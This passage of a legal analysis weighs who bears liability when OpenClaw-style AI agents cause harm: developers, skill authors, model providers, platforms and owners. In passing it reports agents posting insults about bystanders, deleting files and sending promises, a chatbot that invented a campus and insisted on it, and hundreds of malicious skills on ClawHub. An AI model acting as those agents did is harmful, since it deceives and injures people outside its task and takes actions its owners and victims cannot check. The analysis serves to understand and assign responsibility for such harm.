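**The framework's developers** chose the default settings, which leave the sandbox off. Authorities in two countries have criticised those defaults, and that criticism would help a claimant argue that the developers knew of the danger. Courts can treat a design decision as negligent. Zhao reports that in March a California jury found Meta negligent in designing Instagram and liable for harm to a young user. But OpenClaw's developers give the software away with warnings, cannot see how anyone uses it, and cannot stop a copy that an owner has altered. IMDA thinks that giving OpenClaw broad powers should be "an intentional decision", which puts much of the burden on the owner. An owner's claim against the developers is weak if they made that decision knowingly, and stronger if they never learned that the sandbox existed.

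OpenClaw's licence disclaims liability, and the developers could rely on this against an owner who accepted the licence, but Shambaugh never did. A bystander like him has no contract with the developers to sue under, though negligence claims generally don't require one. The claimant would have to choose whom to sue among hundreds of volunteers, but the OpenClaw Foundation is now a more obvious defendant.

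**A skill's author** is the easiest party to blame when the skill was built to steal, because the author could hardly claim the harm was an accident. According to IMDA, the security company Koi Security counted 341 malicious skills on ClawHub on 1 February and 824 by 16 February. An honest author is much harder to blame, because somebody who writes instructions for searching a mailbox can't know that an owner will combine them with a forum account and a shell.

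**The model provider** trains the model, often charges for its use, and receives the prompts that lead to each action. It is therefore more likely than the developers to spot abuse as it happens. But it cannot tell whether an owner was entitled to cancel a booking, and it sees only some of the agent's activity when the owner switches between models.

A Chinese court has already decided a claim against an AI provider, though the case involved a chatbot rather than an agent. In June 2025 the chatbot invented a university campus, insisted that it existed, and promised the user 100,000 yuan if the answer proved wrong. The user sued for 9,999 yuan, but the Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed the claim in January 2026, and the judgment is final, according to Liang, a lawyer at Gowling WLG. The Chinese newspaper report *AI“承诺”生成内容有误将赔偿* (2026) explains the court's reasoning that an AI has no legal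 personality, so it cannot make a promise of its own or act as the company's representative.

The ruling favours providers, but an agent can do damage that a false answer can't. The company argued that the user had suffered no actual loss, which would not apply to an owner whose files an agent had deleted. The ruling also doesn't settle whether an owner must honour a promise that an agent sends from the owner's account. The company had not asked its chatbot to make promises, whereas an owner may have told the agent to negotiate.

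Under the September guidance, a provider may be liable if it receives proper notice of infringing content from its service and fails to act promptly. This rule works well when the provider hosts the content. If an agent has already published an insult on its own blog, the provider can't take the post down, though it can refuse to generate more text.

The platform can remove an agent's post, and it can't claim ignorance once someone has complained. Moltbook has the further difficulty that it did more than host posts. It also gave agents an instruction file on how to behave and how often to return. Its defence is that it did not write the posts and could not review millions of them in advance. Its terms make users responsible for their agents, but a person insulted by an agent may never have agreed to them.

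Several of these parties can be at fault at once. If an owner leaves the sandbox off, installs a malicious skill and loses a colleague's data, the colleague might have claims against both the owner and the skill's author. Suing the owner will often be more practical because the author is harder to find.

### Finding the owner and proving fault

Sometimes nobody can find the owner. The owner of the agent MJ Rathbun is still anonymous and has deleted its server. A court might order a model provider to disclose payment details or a platform to disclose an email address, but an owner who runs a model at home and posts on a forum without logins may leave neither. Even when the owner is known, they may live in another country, where enforcing a judgment costs more than the harm did. For a small loss, such as a place in a Pilates class, almost any legal action would cost more than the loss itself.

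A victim who has to prove carelessness also needs records that the owner controls. IMDA notes that OpenClaw by default writes its logs to a temporary folder that the computer clears at every restart. An owner can therefore destroy the evidence by accident. The Chinese guidance eases a similar problem in copyright cases, where a developer who denies infringement may have to produce its training records. A comparable rule for agents would help only if owners were required to keep logs.

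Victims can sometimes get a remedy without identifying the agent's owner. According to CADE, Chinese courts may issue an injunction when AI-generated content threatens serious and irreversible harm. Such an injunction could require a platform to remove a false accusation even if its author is unknown, but it would not compensate the victim.
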